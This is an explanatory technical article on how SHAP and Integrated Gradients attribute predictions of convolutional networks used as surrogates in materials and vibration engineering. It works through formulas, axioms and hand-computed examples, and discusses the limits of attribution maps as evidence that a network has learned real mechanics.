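# SHAP and Integrated Gradients as checks on convolutional networks in engineering prediction

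## Why engineers ask what a convolutional network has used

A convolutional network is a neural network that slides small learned filters over an image or a signal and combines their responses into a prediction. Engineers train such networks to estimate the stiffness or strength of a material from a picture of its internal structure, or to detect a damaged machine part from its vibrations. A trained network holds thousands or millions of numerical weights, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them which parts of the picture or signal a prediction depends on. SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) and Integrated Gradients are widely used to find this out after training. Each method divides a prediction among the parts of the input, and engineers usually draw the result as a coloured map. When the colour falls on the fibres of a composite or the struts of a foam, many engineers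 conclude that the network has learned real mechanics. How well the map supports that conclusion depends on what the network does, what the method computes and what further tests accompany it.

### From an image or a signal to a prediction

In *Prediction and optimization of mechanical properties of composites using convolutional neural networks*, Abueidda, Almasri and colleagues (2019) studied a simple material, a flat checkerboard of stiff and soft square cells with a crack running in from one edge. Stiff cells have a Young's modulus (the standard measure of stiffness) of 1 gigapascal (GPa), and soft cells have one of 0.1 GPa. The network's input is an 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 grid, with zeros for stiff cells and ones for soft cells. The network predicts the whole sheet's modulus, strength and toughness (the energy needed to make the crack grow).

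A filter is a small block of weights. At each position on the grid, the network multiplies the cells under the filter by those weights and adds up the products. For example, a filter with just two weights side by side, −1 and +1, detects boundaries. On this grid it returns 0 where two neighbouring cells are of the same material, +1 where a stiff cell has a soft one to its right, and −1 in the opposite case. Real filters are larger, and a network has many of them. Training sets their weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the predictions come close to the known answers. Most networks then set negative responses to zero. Many also contain pooling layers, which keep only the largest response in each small window. This shrinks the picture but preserves roughly where each pattern appeared. Later layers apply filters to the responses of earlier ones and react to larger patterns, and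 a final layer weights and combines the results into a number. Abueidda and colleagues stacked six convolutional layers in this way.

Convolutional networks also work on signals, using filters that slide along time. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) split recordings of bearing vibrations into quarter-second segments of 16,000 measurements and trained a convolutional network to label each segment as healthy or as showing a fault in the bearing's outer ring.

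### Standing in for a simulation

Engineers usually calculate the mechanical properties of materials with finite-element analysis, which splits a part into small elements and solves the equations of mechanics across them. Raaghav, Bikos and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Prediction of the Mechanical Properties of Composites with CNNs*, call it the industry standard for composites. One simulation commonly takes from seconds to hours, which is acceptable for a single design but slow for a search through many. Abueidda and colleagues searched for better checkerboard designs with a genetic algorithm, which creates new designs from the best of the old ones. They used 1,024 designs per generation and up to 150 generations, or as many as 153,600 evaluations. Run one after another at one minute each, that many evaluations would take more than a hundred days.

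A surrogate model is a fast learned model that stands in for a slow simulation. *Deep neural networks based predictive-generative framework for designing composite materials* (2021) describes a typical one, a network that takes an image of a composite and returns the elastic moduli that finite-element analysis would otherwise compute. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a survey of the field, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn that a surrogate obscures how the input variables affect the physical response, and that its accuracy may drop outside the range of its training data.

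A design search tends to move toward that region. Abueidda and colleagues drew their larger training set at random from 2<sup>128</sup> possible patterns. If every pattern was equally likely to be drawn, nearly all the training patterns had close to half their cells soft. The strongest designs that the search returned had only about a quarter of their cells soft, and the stiffest had none. The stiffness result is easy to check because a sheet made entirely of the stiff material must be the stiffest. The strength result is harder to check, because a finite-element run on the winning design would verify only that design. It would not show whether the search had passed over a better one because the network's prediction for it was wrong.

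### What a test score leaves open

Engineers usually report accuracy on a test set: examples from the same source as the training data, held back until training is over. For a numerical prediction the common score is R², the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for sample $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the mean every time. Suppose three samples have stiffnesses of 8, 10 and 12 GPa and the model predicts 8.5, 10 and 11.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 8, so R² is 1 − 0.5/8, or about 0.94.

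R² measures errors against the spread of the data, so a model can score well and still make large errors. Abueidda and colleagues also fitted a plain linear model, with one weight per cell, to the 8-by-8 checkerboards. It reached an R² of 0.916, but its predictions of the modulus were off by more than 25 per cent on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for the convolutional network. The linear model's weights were readable, however. The largest ones were near the crack tip and favoured a soft cell at the tip with stiff cells beside it, as the mechanics of the problem would suggest. The convolutional network is more accurate but has no single weight per cell, so engineers lose the very information they would want to check.

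Even a near-perfect score on the test set does not supply that information. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate the problem with a toy task. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. A test set with the same arrangement cannot separate them, because all three do well on it. When the researchers broke the link between object and position, the network fell to random guessing, which gave its rule away. (This was a fully connected network. Sliding filters would have blocked the position rule, though they offer no general protection.)

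Position was a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not under new conditions. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. It performed surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. A network trained on microstructure images could learn a similar shortcut if, say, the stiffer specimens all came from a laboratory with a brighter microscope lamp. Networks can also fit the same data well using different rules. Palar and colleagues list this "Rashomon effect", the existence of many equally accurate models that differ in substance, among the basic difficulties of surrogate modelling.

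A distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data met in use. The bearing network of Decker and colleagues missed more faults under such shifts. The training data came from artificially damaged bearings at 1,500 revolutions per minute, and on those data the network found 99.9 per cent of the faults. On bearings with genuine damage it found 95.6 per cent, and at 900 revolutions per minute only 58.1 per cent. Its alarms remained almost always correct, so a user who looked only at false alarms would not have noticed the drop. A shortcut could explain the drop. The impacts from a damaged outer ring repeat at a rate that depends on the speed of rotation, so a rule tied to one fixed rate would fail at another speed. Other explanations would fit the figures equally well, and an engineer needs to know what the network responded to in order to choose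 between them.

### Credit and sensitivity

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, computed after training and without changing the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both produce post-hoc explanations in the form of an attribution map, a set of scores that divides the prediction among the parts of the input, with one score per pixel, time step or region.

Talk of "important" pixels tends to blur two different quantities. Sensitivity is how much the output changes for a small change of an input, which for a function $f$ is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Attribution is how much of the output the method credits to that input. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, a study of convolutional networks in geoscience, pull the two apart with the function

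$$f(x_1, x_2) = \sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$$

at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is cos(0) = 1, and with respect to $x_2$ it is −sin(0) = 0, so a small nudge to $x_1$ moves the output and a small nudge to $x_2$ hardly does. The contributions run the other way. The sine term adds 0 to the output and the cosine term adds 1, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. (That division compares each term with its own absence. A different comparison would divide the output differently.)

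Sensitivity and attribution also have different units. The sensitivity of stiffness to fibre volume fraction, the share of a composite's volume that is fibre, is measured in GPa per unit of fraction, while an attribution is measured in GPa. An engineer needs attribution to explain why a specimen came out 2 GPa above the average, but sensitivity to find where a little extra material would help. An attribution map may indicate the wrong place to add it.

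### Three claims behind one map

Optimism about maps comes mostly from engineering papers that present them alongside accuracy figures as a form of verification. *Predicting Mechanical Properties of Lignin-Containing Polyurethane Rigid Foams from Microstructure* (2026) applies Grad-CAM, a related method that marks the image regions that most influence a prediction, to electron-microscope images of foam. The strongest marks fell on dense struts, and the paper treats this as confirmation that the network had learned physical relations between geometry and properties rather than spurious correlations. *Transferable 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Elastic Constants Prediction in Nanoporous Metals* (2026) goes further with SHAP maps of a network that predicts stiffness from a three-dimensional grid of the metal's structure. The paper interprets high scores as marking the regions whose removal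 would reduce stiffness most, and it also uses the maps to locate "weak links" where added material would help most.

For a map to count as a successful check of this kind, three claims have to hold:

1. The map is faithful to the network: its scores correctly report how the output depends on the input.
2. The prediction depends on the highlighted feature, meaning the thing the engineer names when looking at the map, such as strut thickness.
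3. That feature is the physically relevant one, and it stays so in new conditions.

A faithful map doesn't establish that the network depends on a named feature, because the map scores only pixels. An engineer may see colour on a strut and conclude that the network uses the strut's thickness, but the same pixels also carry brightness, texture and sharp edges, and the network may respond to any of these. To test whether it uses thickness, the engineer has to change the thickness, keep everything else as constant as possible, and see whether the prediction changes. Showing that the feature is physically relevant then requires evidence about the material itself. If a map for the pneumonia classifier had faithfully credited the metal token, and the prediction had really depended on that token, the classifier would still have been useless at the next hospital.

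A map can therefore expose a shortcut more easily than it can certify a network as sound. Exposing a shortcut requires only that the map is faithful and that the prediction depends on the suspicious feature. Certifying the network requires all three claims, plus some assurance that the map has not missed a shortcut elsewhere. The porous-metal interpretation requires even more, because it uses scores computed from a network to forecast what cutting away or adding metal would do to a sample. Its "weak link" claim also infers the effect of a change from credit, and the sine-and-cosine example shows that the two can disagree. Simulating the altered structure would test such a forecast directly.

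An expert can judge by eye whether a map is plausible, which is different from whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction for language-processing models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because they could take a sensible-looking highlight as a sign that the answer was correct, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

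A map can look plausible especially easily in images of materials, because the parts that carry load are often also the parts that catch the eye. A method that only traced bright edges in a foam image would highlight the struts, whatever the network had computed. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a network relied on light from the microscope lamp, a faithful map would look absurd, and an engineer who dismissed it as a bad map would miss what the network had used.

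The doubts come largely from researchers who test attribution methods, often on artificial tasks designed so that the correct map is known beforehand. Mamalakis and colleagues, who are among them, point out that an explanation can make physical sense without matching the strategy the model uses, and that what makes sense depends on what each scientist already believes about the problem. Palar and colleagues are much more favourable to these tools and want surrogate modelling to include them from the start, but they also separate explanation from validation, which must measure a surrogate's error and reliability independently. These doubts don't justify discarding the maps. Jacovi and Goldberg reject an all-or-nothing standard of faithfulness because every explanation simplifies the model and some input will always reveal a difference between the two. They propose asking how faithful a method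 is for a particular model, task and kind of input, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

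## How Integrated Gradients computes an attribution map

Integrated Gradients calculates each pixel's contribution to a prediction from the prediction's sensitivity to that pixel. It measures this sensitivity at a series of images leading up to the one an engineer wants explained, then averages the measurements and scales the result. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for networks whose output lies between 0 and 1, but the formula works equally well for a network that predicts stiffness.

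### The formula and the algorithm

The method needs a trained network $F$, the input $x$ to explain, and a reference input $x'$ to compare it with, which papers on Integrated Gradients call the baseline. For images a common choice is an all-black picture. The attribution to pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

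The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is the change in pixel $i$ from its reference value to its input value. $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a blend of the two images. At α = 0 it is the reference, at α = 1 it is the real input, and at α = 0.5 every pixel is halfway between. With a black reference, the blends look like the same picture at increasing brightness. The partial derivative is the sensitivity of the prediction to pixel $i$ at one blend, and the integral averages this sensitivity over all the blends. The attribution is therefore the change in the pixel times the average sensitivity. A pixel with the same value in both images always gets zero attribution, no matter how much the network relies on it.

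Computers approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, $m$:

1. Choose the reference input.
2. Make $m$ blends at evenly spaced values of α.
3. Run each blend through the network and compute the gradient, meaning the partial derivatives for all the pixels together. Backpropagation does this in one pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input.
4. Average the $m$ gradients, pixel by pixel.
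5. Multiply each average by $x_i - x'_i$.

The number of passes depends on the number of steps $m$, not the number of pixels, so the method is practical for large images. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 steps sufficient, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

### Two pixels by hand

Suppose an image has only two pixels, each running from 0 (soft) to 1 (stiff), and a network has learned this function for the stiffness in GPa:

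$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2.82 + 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1^2x_2$$

At the reference (0, 0) the prediction is 2.82 GPa, and at the input (1, 1) it is 8.82 GPa. The method has to divide the difference of 6 GPa. The two derivatives are $3 + 4x_1x_2$ and $1 + 2x_1^2$. On the way from the reference to the input both pixels equal α, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 (3 + 4\alpha^2)\, d\alpha = 3 + \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 4.33 \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 (1 + 2\alpha^2)\, d\alpha = 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 1.67$$

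A program using two steps might calculate the gradient at the middle of each half of the path, at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. Sundararajan and colleagues' formula instead uses the gradient at the end of each step, at α = 0.5 and α = 1.

| Calculation | Pixel 1 (GPa) | Pixel 2 (GPa) | Sum (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 4.33 | 1.67 | 6 |
| Two steps, midpoints | 4.25 | 1.625 | 5.875 |
| Two steps, endpoints | 5.5 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
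| Plain gradient at the input, times distance | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The plain gradient overshoots because the last term of the function is steepest at the end of the path. The midpoint version differs from the total by 0.125 GPa with two steps and by 0.005 GPa with ten.

The attributions are in GPa because each one is a sensitivity, in GPa per unit of pixel value, multiplied by a distance in pixel value. In a classifier they would be fractions of a class score, which few people need to read as quantities, but in regression the quantity matters. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that both the size and the sign of the attributions have a meaning because the attributions add up to the change in output. The first pixel accounts for 4.33 of the 6 GPa, and a negative attribution would mean that a pixel had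 lowered the prediction. Neither pixel gets credit for the first 2.82 GPa, which the network already predicts at the reference. A different reference would change both the amount to be divided and the pixels' shares.

### Saturation

A single gradient at the input would be cheaper than a whole series. The reason for following a path is saturation, where a function rises with an input and then levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with one input and one ReLU (rectified linear unit), the operation that sets negative values to zero:

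$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. Its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so a plain gradient map would attribute nothing to the input, even though only the input could have raised the output. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 instead averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in output.

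A stiffness network could saturate in the same way if its prediction stopped rising once a region held enough fibre. In a specimen with plenty of fibre the gradient there would be close to zero, and the fibre would vanish from a gradient map. (As an answer to whether still more fibre would help, zero would be correct.)

### What the sum can check

Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the reference. It follows from the chain rule. Adding the formula over all pixels gives the total rate at which the output changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change:

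$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(x')$$

The derivation requires the gradient to exist almost everywhere along the path. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, gave a proof covering networks with ReLUs and pooling under this condition, which the original proof had not stated properly. In their example, the condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are equal at every point and the gradient does not exist where they are equal. Pooling layers take such maxima, and software uses a rule to break ties so that it still returns a gradient.

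When the condition holds, any gap between the computed sum and the true difference must come from the finite number of steps. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error of the summed integral. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the gap for this reason and adding steps when it is too large. They treat a gap of up to 5 per cent as close enough.

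The number of steps needed varies widely. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the gap on about 40,000 photographs with InceptionV3, a standard image classifier. The gap averaged 71 per cent of the true difference with 16 steps, 37 per cent with 32, 17 per cent with 64 and 6.6 per cent with 128. The gradients changed fastest at about α = 0.1, where the darkened picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. Placing more of the steps there cut the gap to 40 per cent with 16 steps but barely changed it with 128. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides an output among pathways inside a network, reports a gap below 1 per cent with only 8 steps on images of the digit 3.

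A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum. For $f = x_1^3 - x_2^3$ with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. A single step at the endpoint gives 3 and −3, but both pairs add up to the correct total of 0. Swain and Singhi therefore treat the gap as a lower bound on the true error. A stricter check is to recompute the map with many more steps and compare the scores one by one. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* does this for its pathways, using the values at 512 steps as the standard.

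Attributions can add up to the correct total however the method divides it between the pixels. In the two-pixel example, the attributions to pixels 1 and 2 would be 3 and 3 if the path raised pixel 1 to 1 before changing pixel 2, and 5 and 1 if it raised them in the opposite order. Both pairs add up to 6 GPa, so both pass the check, as would any arbitrary pair with that sum. The check also doesn't test whether the network has learned mechanics, so a network that relied on the microscope lamp could also pass.

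### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which division is right. If blanking out highly scored pixels changes the prediction, for example, the reason may simply be that the network has never seen such a damaged image. They turned to axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have:

- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the reference differ in one pixel only, and the predictions differ, that pixel gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail this under saturation. A companion axiom, which later papers call *dummy*, requires a score of zero for any pixel that the function ignores.
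- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same map, whatever their internal weights.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the two predictions.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps. Converting the output from GPa to megapascals therefore multiplies every score by 1,000.
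- *Symmetry*: if swapping two pixels never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal scores.

Implementation invariance guarantees matching maps only for networks that give the same output on every possible input. Two networks with the same test score may not meet that condition. The blends between the reference and the real image usually lie outside the test set, and the networks may behave quite differently on them. Their maps can therefore differ and both still be correct.

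### How far uniqueness goes

The original paper also claimed that Integrated Gradients was, in a certain sense, the only method with these properties. Path methods accumulate gradients along some route from the reference to the input. A theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a joint project was supposed to show that only these methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The paper then argued that the straight line is the only route that preserves symmetry.

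Both steps have counterexamples. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that the economic theorem assumes costs that never fall as demand rises and shares that are never negative. Neither assumption holds for a neural network, whose prediction may drop as a pixel brightens. They constructed a route on which an input doubles back. The resulting method satisfies all four axioms, but it can assign a negative score even for a function that never decreases, which no mixture of one-way routes can do. Lerma and Lucas gave a counterexample to the second step. The symmetry axiom constrains the route only when two inputs share the same start and end values, so a route can be straight in those cases and bend in all others. They admitted that their counterexample is artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines because of it.

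Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved four repaired versions, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients by a different set of requirements:

1. Among methods that follow a single one-way route, it is the only one that preserves symmetry and is unaffected by a change of input units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius.
2. Among attribution methods in general, it is the only one that satisfies linearity, completeness and indifference to units, never gives a negative score when the function is non-decreasing towards the input, and divides credit in proportion to the inputs whenever the output depends only on their sum.
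3. It is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, dummy and "symmetric monotonicity". This last axiom says that if the output is everywhere at least as steep in one input as in another, the first must get at least as much credit per unit of change. (Networks with ReLUs need an adapted version or an extra axiom.)
4. For smooth functions, it is the only method that divides a product of inputs according to their exponents and whose scores for ever better polynomial approximations approach its scores for the function itself.

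The fourth version makes the two-pixel result easy to verify. The term $2x_1^2x_2$ contributes 2 GPa at the input. Because it contains $x_1$ twice and $x_2$ once, Integrated Gradients splits it 2 to 1, giving 1.33 GPa to $x_1$ and 0.67 GPa to $x_2$. Adding the 3 GPa and 1 GPa that the pixels contribute separately gives totals of 4.33 and 1.67 GPa. Shapley values, on which SHAP relies, would split the term evenly and give totals of 4 and 2 GPa.

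These theorems show that an engineer who wants all the properties in one of the sets has to use Integrated Gradients. They don't show that the properties suit the engineer's question, and the axioms that single out Integrated Gradients are the less obvious ones. For example, a chain has two links with strengths of 1 and 3 kilonewtons, and the reference is zero for both. The chain is as strong as its weaker link, so its strength is min(x₁, x₂), a function that Sundararajan and colleagues also use. Integrated Gradients gives the whole kilonewton to the weaker link, which suits someone deciding which link to reinforce. Shapley values give half to each link, which suits someone who wants to record that the chain needs both. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two somewhat subjective, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.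 A theorem about the method also holds equally for good and bad networks, so the method's uniqueness is not evidence about any particular network.

### Why the maps look noisy

On real images, Integrated Gradients often gives high scores to scattered pixels that mean nothing to an expert. This speckle arises partly because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border to the next, where a ReLU switches on or off. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

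*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) shows that in plain fully connected networks with random starting weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers up to the output. At ten layers the correlation is below 0.001, and the gradients look like white noise. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the result. With these connections and suitable rescaling, the correlation falls only about as fast as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Convolutional networks of up to 50 layers showed the same contrast between plain and skip-connected networks on small photographs. These results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect this loss of correlation to lessen as training proceeds.

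In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, although the trained network classified every intermediate image correctly. Integrated Gradients averages derivatives along a path, which removes some of this fluctuation from its map, but Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) report in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that substantial noise remains.

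Using more steps removes the speckle caused by numerical integration error. If the speckle looks the same at 200 and 400 steps, it is part of the exact attributions, and more steps won't remove it.

SmoothGrad, a method from Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the image, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. It works with plain gradients or with Integrated Gradients. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. With Integrated Gradients at 200 steps per copy, 50 copies require 10,000 gradients. The averaged map describes the network's average behaviour around the image rather than its behaviour for that image alone, so the attributions add up to a different total. In the two-pixel example, 20 per cent noise would raise the expected total from 6 to 6.08 GPa. If the image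 is a checkerboard of zeros and ones, the noisy copies are not possible designs.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, so their finding that smoothing makes maps look more coherent concerns only plausibility. Myana and colleagues compared smoothed plain gradients with Integrated Gradients on six image classifiers, using three tests that reveal or remove pixels in order of score. The smoothed gradients did worse than Integrated Gradients on every test for every network. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, since the underlying methods also differ, but it doesn't support the idea that cleaner maps are more faithful.

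Smilkov and colleagues allow that the speckle may be correct, since scattered pixels could be central to a network's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether such noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method. Newer variants mostly try to remove it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) replaces the straight line with a path that introduces the image's dominant structures first. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives less weight to gradients near the reference and proves that this lowers the variance, assuming the fluctuations are random and uncorrelated.

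Some of these changes violate an axiom. At each step, the method of Myana and colleagues divides the change in output using weights that are always positive, even for a pixel with zero gradient. Applied to the function $f = x_1$ at a setting they found effective on several networks, it would give about 42 per cent of the credit to a second pixel that the function ignores, although the scores would still add up exactly to the total change in output.

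## How SHAP computes an attribution map

SHAP switches whole pixels or regions between two values and compares the resulting predictions, whereas Integrated Gradients changes all the pixels together in small steps and averages the slope of the prediction along the way. SHAP divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP and treats the parts of the input as the players and the prediction as the proceeds.

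### An average over orderings

Take the two-pixel stiffness function again,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2.82 + 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1^2x_2$$

with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Start from the reference, switch the pixels to their real values one after the other, and credit each pixel with the change in the prediction at its turn. If pixel 1 goes first, the prediction rises from 2.82 to 5.82 GPa and then to 8.82 GPa, so each pixel gets 3 GPa. If pixel 2 goes first, the prediction rises to 3.82 GPa and then to 8.82 GPa, so pixel 2 gets 1 GPa and pixel 1 gets 5 GPa. The Shapley value is the average over all orderings, here 4 GPa for pixel 1 and 2 GPa for pixel 2.

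For $M$ features the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all features. $S$ is a coalition, a set of features that are already switched on, and $v(S)$ is the prediction with only those features on. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features there are six orderings. Feature 1 comes after feature 2 and before feature 3 in only one of them, so the coalition {2} has a weight of 1/6. The changes within each ordering add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Shapley values are the averages of these changes over all orderings, so they add up to the same total and satisfy completeness.

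Because it is an average, a Shapley value can have the opposite sign to what an engineer might expect from removing the feature. Lundberg and Lee give the example of a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is +1. Yet taking the cough away would raise the score from 2 to 5. A positive score on a strut in a porous metal therefore doesn't establish that the predicted stiffness would fall without the strut, let alone the real stiffness. (Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to share out the sickness score and found that their answers agreed better with SHAP than with other methods. That is evidence of plausibility.)

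### Two ways to divide an interaction

SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions for the terms $3x_1$ and $x_2$, which involve one pixel each, but different attributions for $2x_1^2x_2$, which involves both pixels and contributes 2 GPa at the input. SHAP switches the pixels on one at a time, and this term stays at zero until both are on. The second pixel therefore receives all 2 GPa in each ordering, and each pixel averages 1 GPa over the two orderings. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path, along which the term's slope in $x_1$ is always twice its slope in $x_2$. It therefore splits the 2 GPa in a 2-to-1 ratio, which brings the total attributions to 4.33 GPa for $x_1$ and 1.67 GPa for $x_2$.

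Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the difference geometrically. The possible values of the two pixels form a square, with the reference at one corner and the input at the opposite one. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal between them, while the Shapley orderings follow the edges. With a single reference, Shapley values therefore depend only on the predictions at the corners. Replacing $x_1^2x_2$ with $x_1x_2^5$ would leave those predictions unchanged, so the Shapley values would remain 4 and 2 GPa, but Integrated Gradients would give five-sixths of the term to pixel 2.

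If we divide each pixel's change into smaller and smaller steps and treat every step as a separate player, SHAP's attributions approach those of Integrated Gradients. Two equal steps per pixel give attributions of 4.17 and 1.83 GPa, and ten steps give 4.30 and 1.70 GPa. Sundararajan and Najmi use this construction to explain why Integrated Gradients extends the Shapley value to smooth functions.

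They also show that each method is the only one that satisfies its set of axioms, under minor technical conditions. The two sets differ in one axiom, which requires Integrated Gradients to credit inputs in proportion to their values when the output depends only on their sum. Suppose a prediction is the cube of the total fibre in two regions that hold 5 units and 1 unit. Integrated Gradients divides the 216 units of output into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, which give the sparse region more credit per unit of fibre than the dense one.

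Shapley values instead require demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls as an input rises, raising that input must not reduce its credit. Integrated Gradients violates this in the two-link chain example. If one link holds 3 kilonewtons, the other gets credit for the chain's entire strength when it holds 2.9 kilonewtons, but none when it holds 3.1. The same increase would raise its Shapley value from 1.45 to 1.5 kilonewtons.

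### What it means for a pixel to be missing

A convolutional network has a fixed number of inputs, so nobody can simply leave a pixel out. Something has to stand in for it, and the value function $v$ specifies what. Lundberg and Lee defined it as a conditional expectation:

$$v(S) = E\,[\,f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\,]$$

This is the average prediction over all inputs $z$ that have the same values as the explained input $x$ at the features in $S$. Someone who knew only those pixels, and knew what specimens usually look like, would expect this prediction. For practical calculation, though, Lundberg and Lee assumed that the missing features were independent of the known ones. Three versions are now in common use:

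- *Baseline* Shapley values take the missing pixels from one fixed reference input, as in the calculation above.
- *Marginal* Shapley values take them from each image in a background set in turn, regardless of the known pixels, and average the predictions.
- *Conditional* Shapley values take them only from images that fit the known pixels.

Suppose that in the real material the two pixels always match, with half the specimens at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The average prediction is then 5.82 GPa, which leaves 3 GPa to divide between the pixels for the input (1, 1). If pixel 1 is known and pixel 2 is drawn independently from the background, $v(\{1\})$ is the average of $f(1, 0)$ and $f(1, 1)$, or 7.32 GPa. Similarly, $v(\{2\})$ is 6.32 GPa. The marginal Shapley values are therefore 2 GPa for pixel 1 and 1 GPa for pixel 2. With conditional filling, either pixel determines the other, so $v(\{1\})$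 and $v(\{2\})$ both equal 8.82 GPa. Whichever pixel is revealed first gets all 3 GPa, so each pixel averages 1.5 GPa over the two orderings.

The conditional values would be the same for the function $2.82 + 6x_1$, which ignores pixel 2. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) describe a similar result with real data in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. A mortality model did not use body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still gave it high importance because it correlated with features the model did use. This makes shortcuts harder to detect. If a stiffness network relied only on the brightness of the microscope lamp, and brighter images tended to show thicker struts, a conditional map would attribute part of the prediction to the struts.

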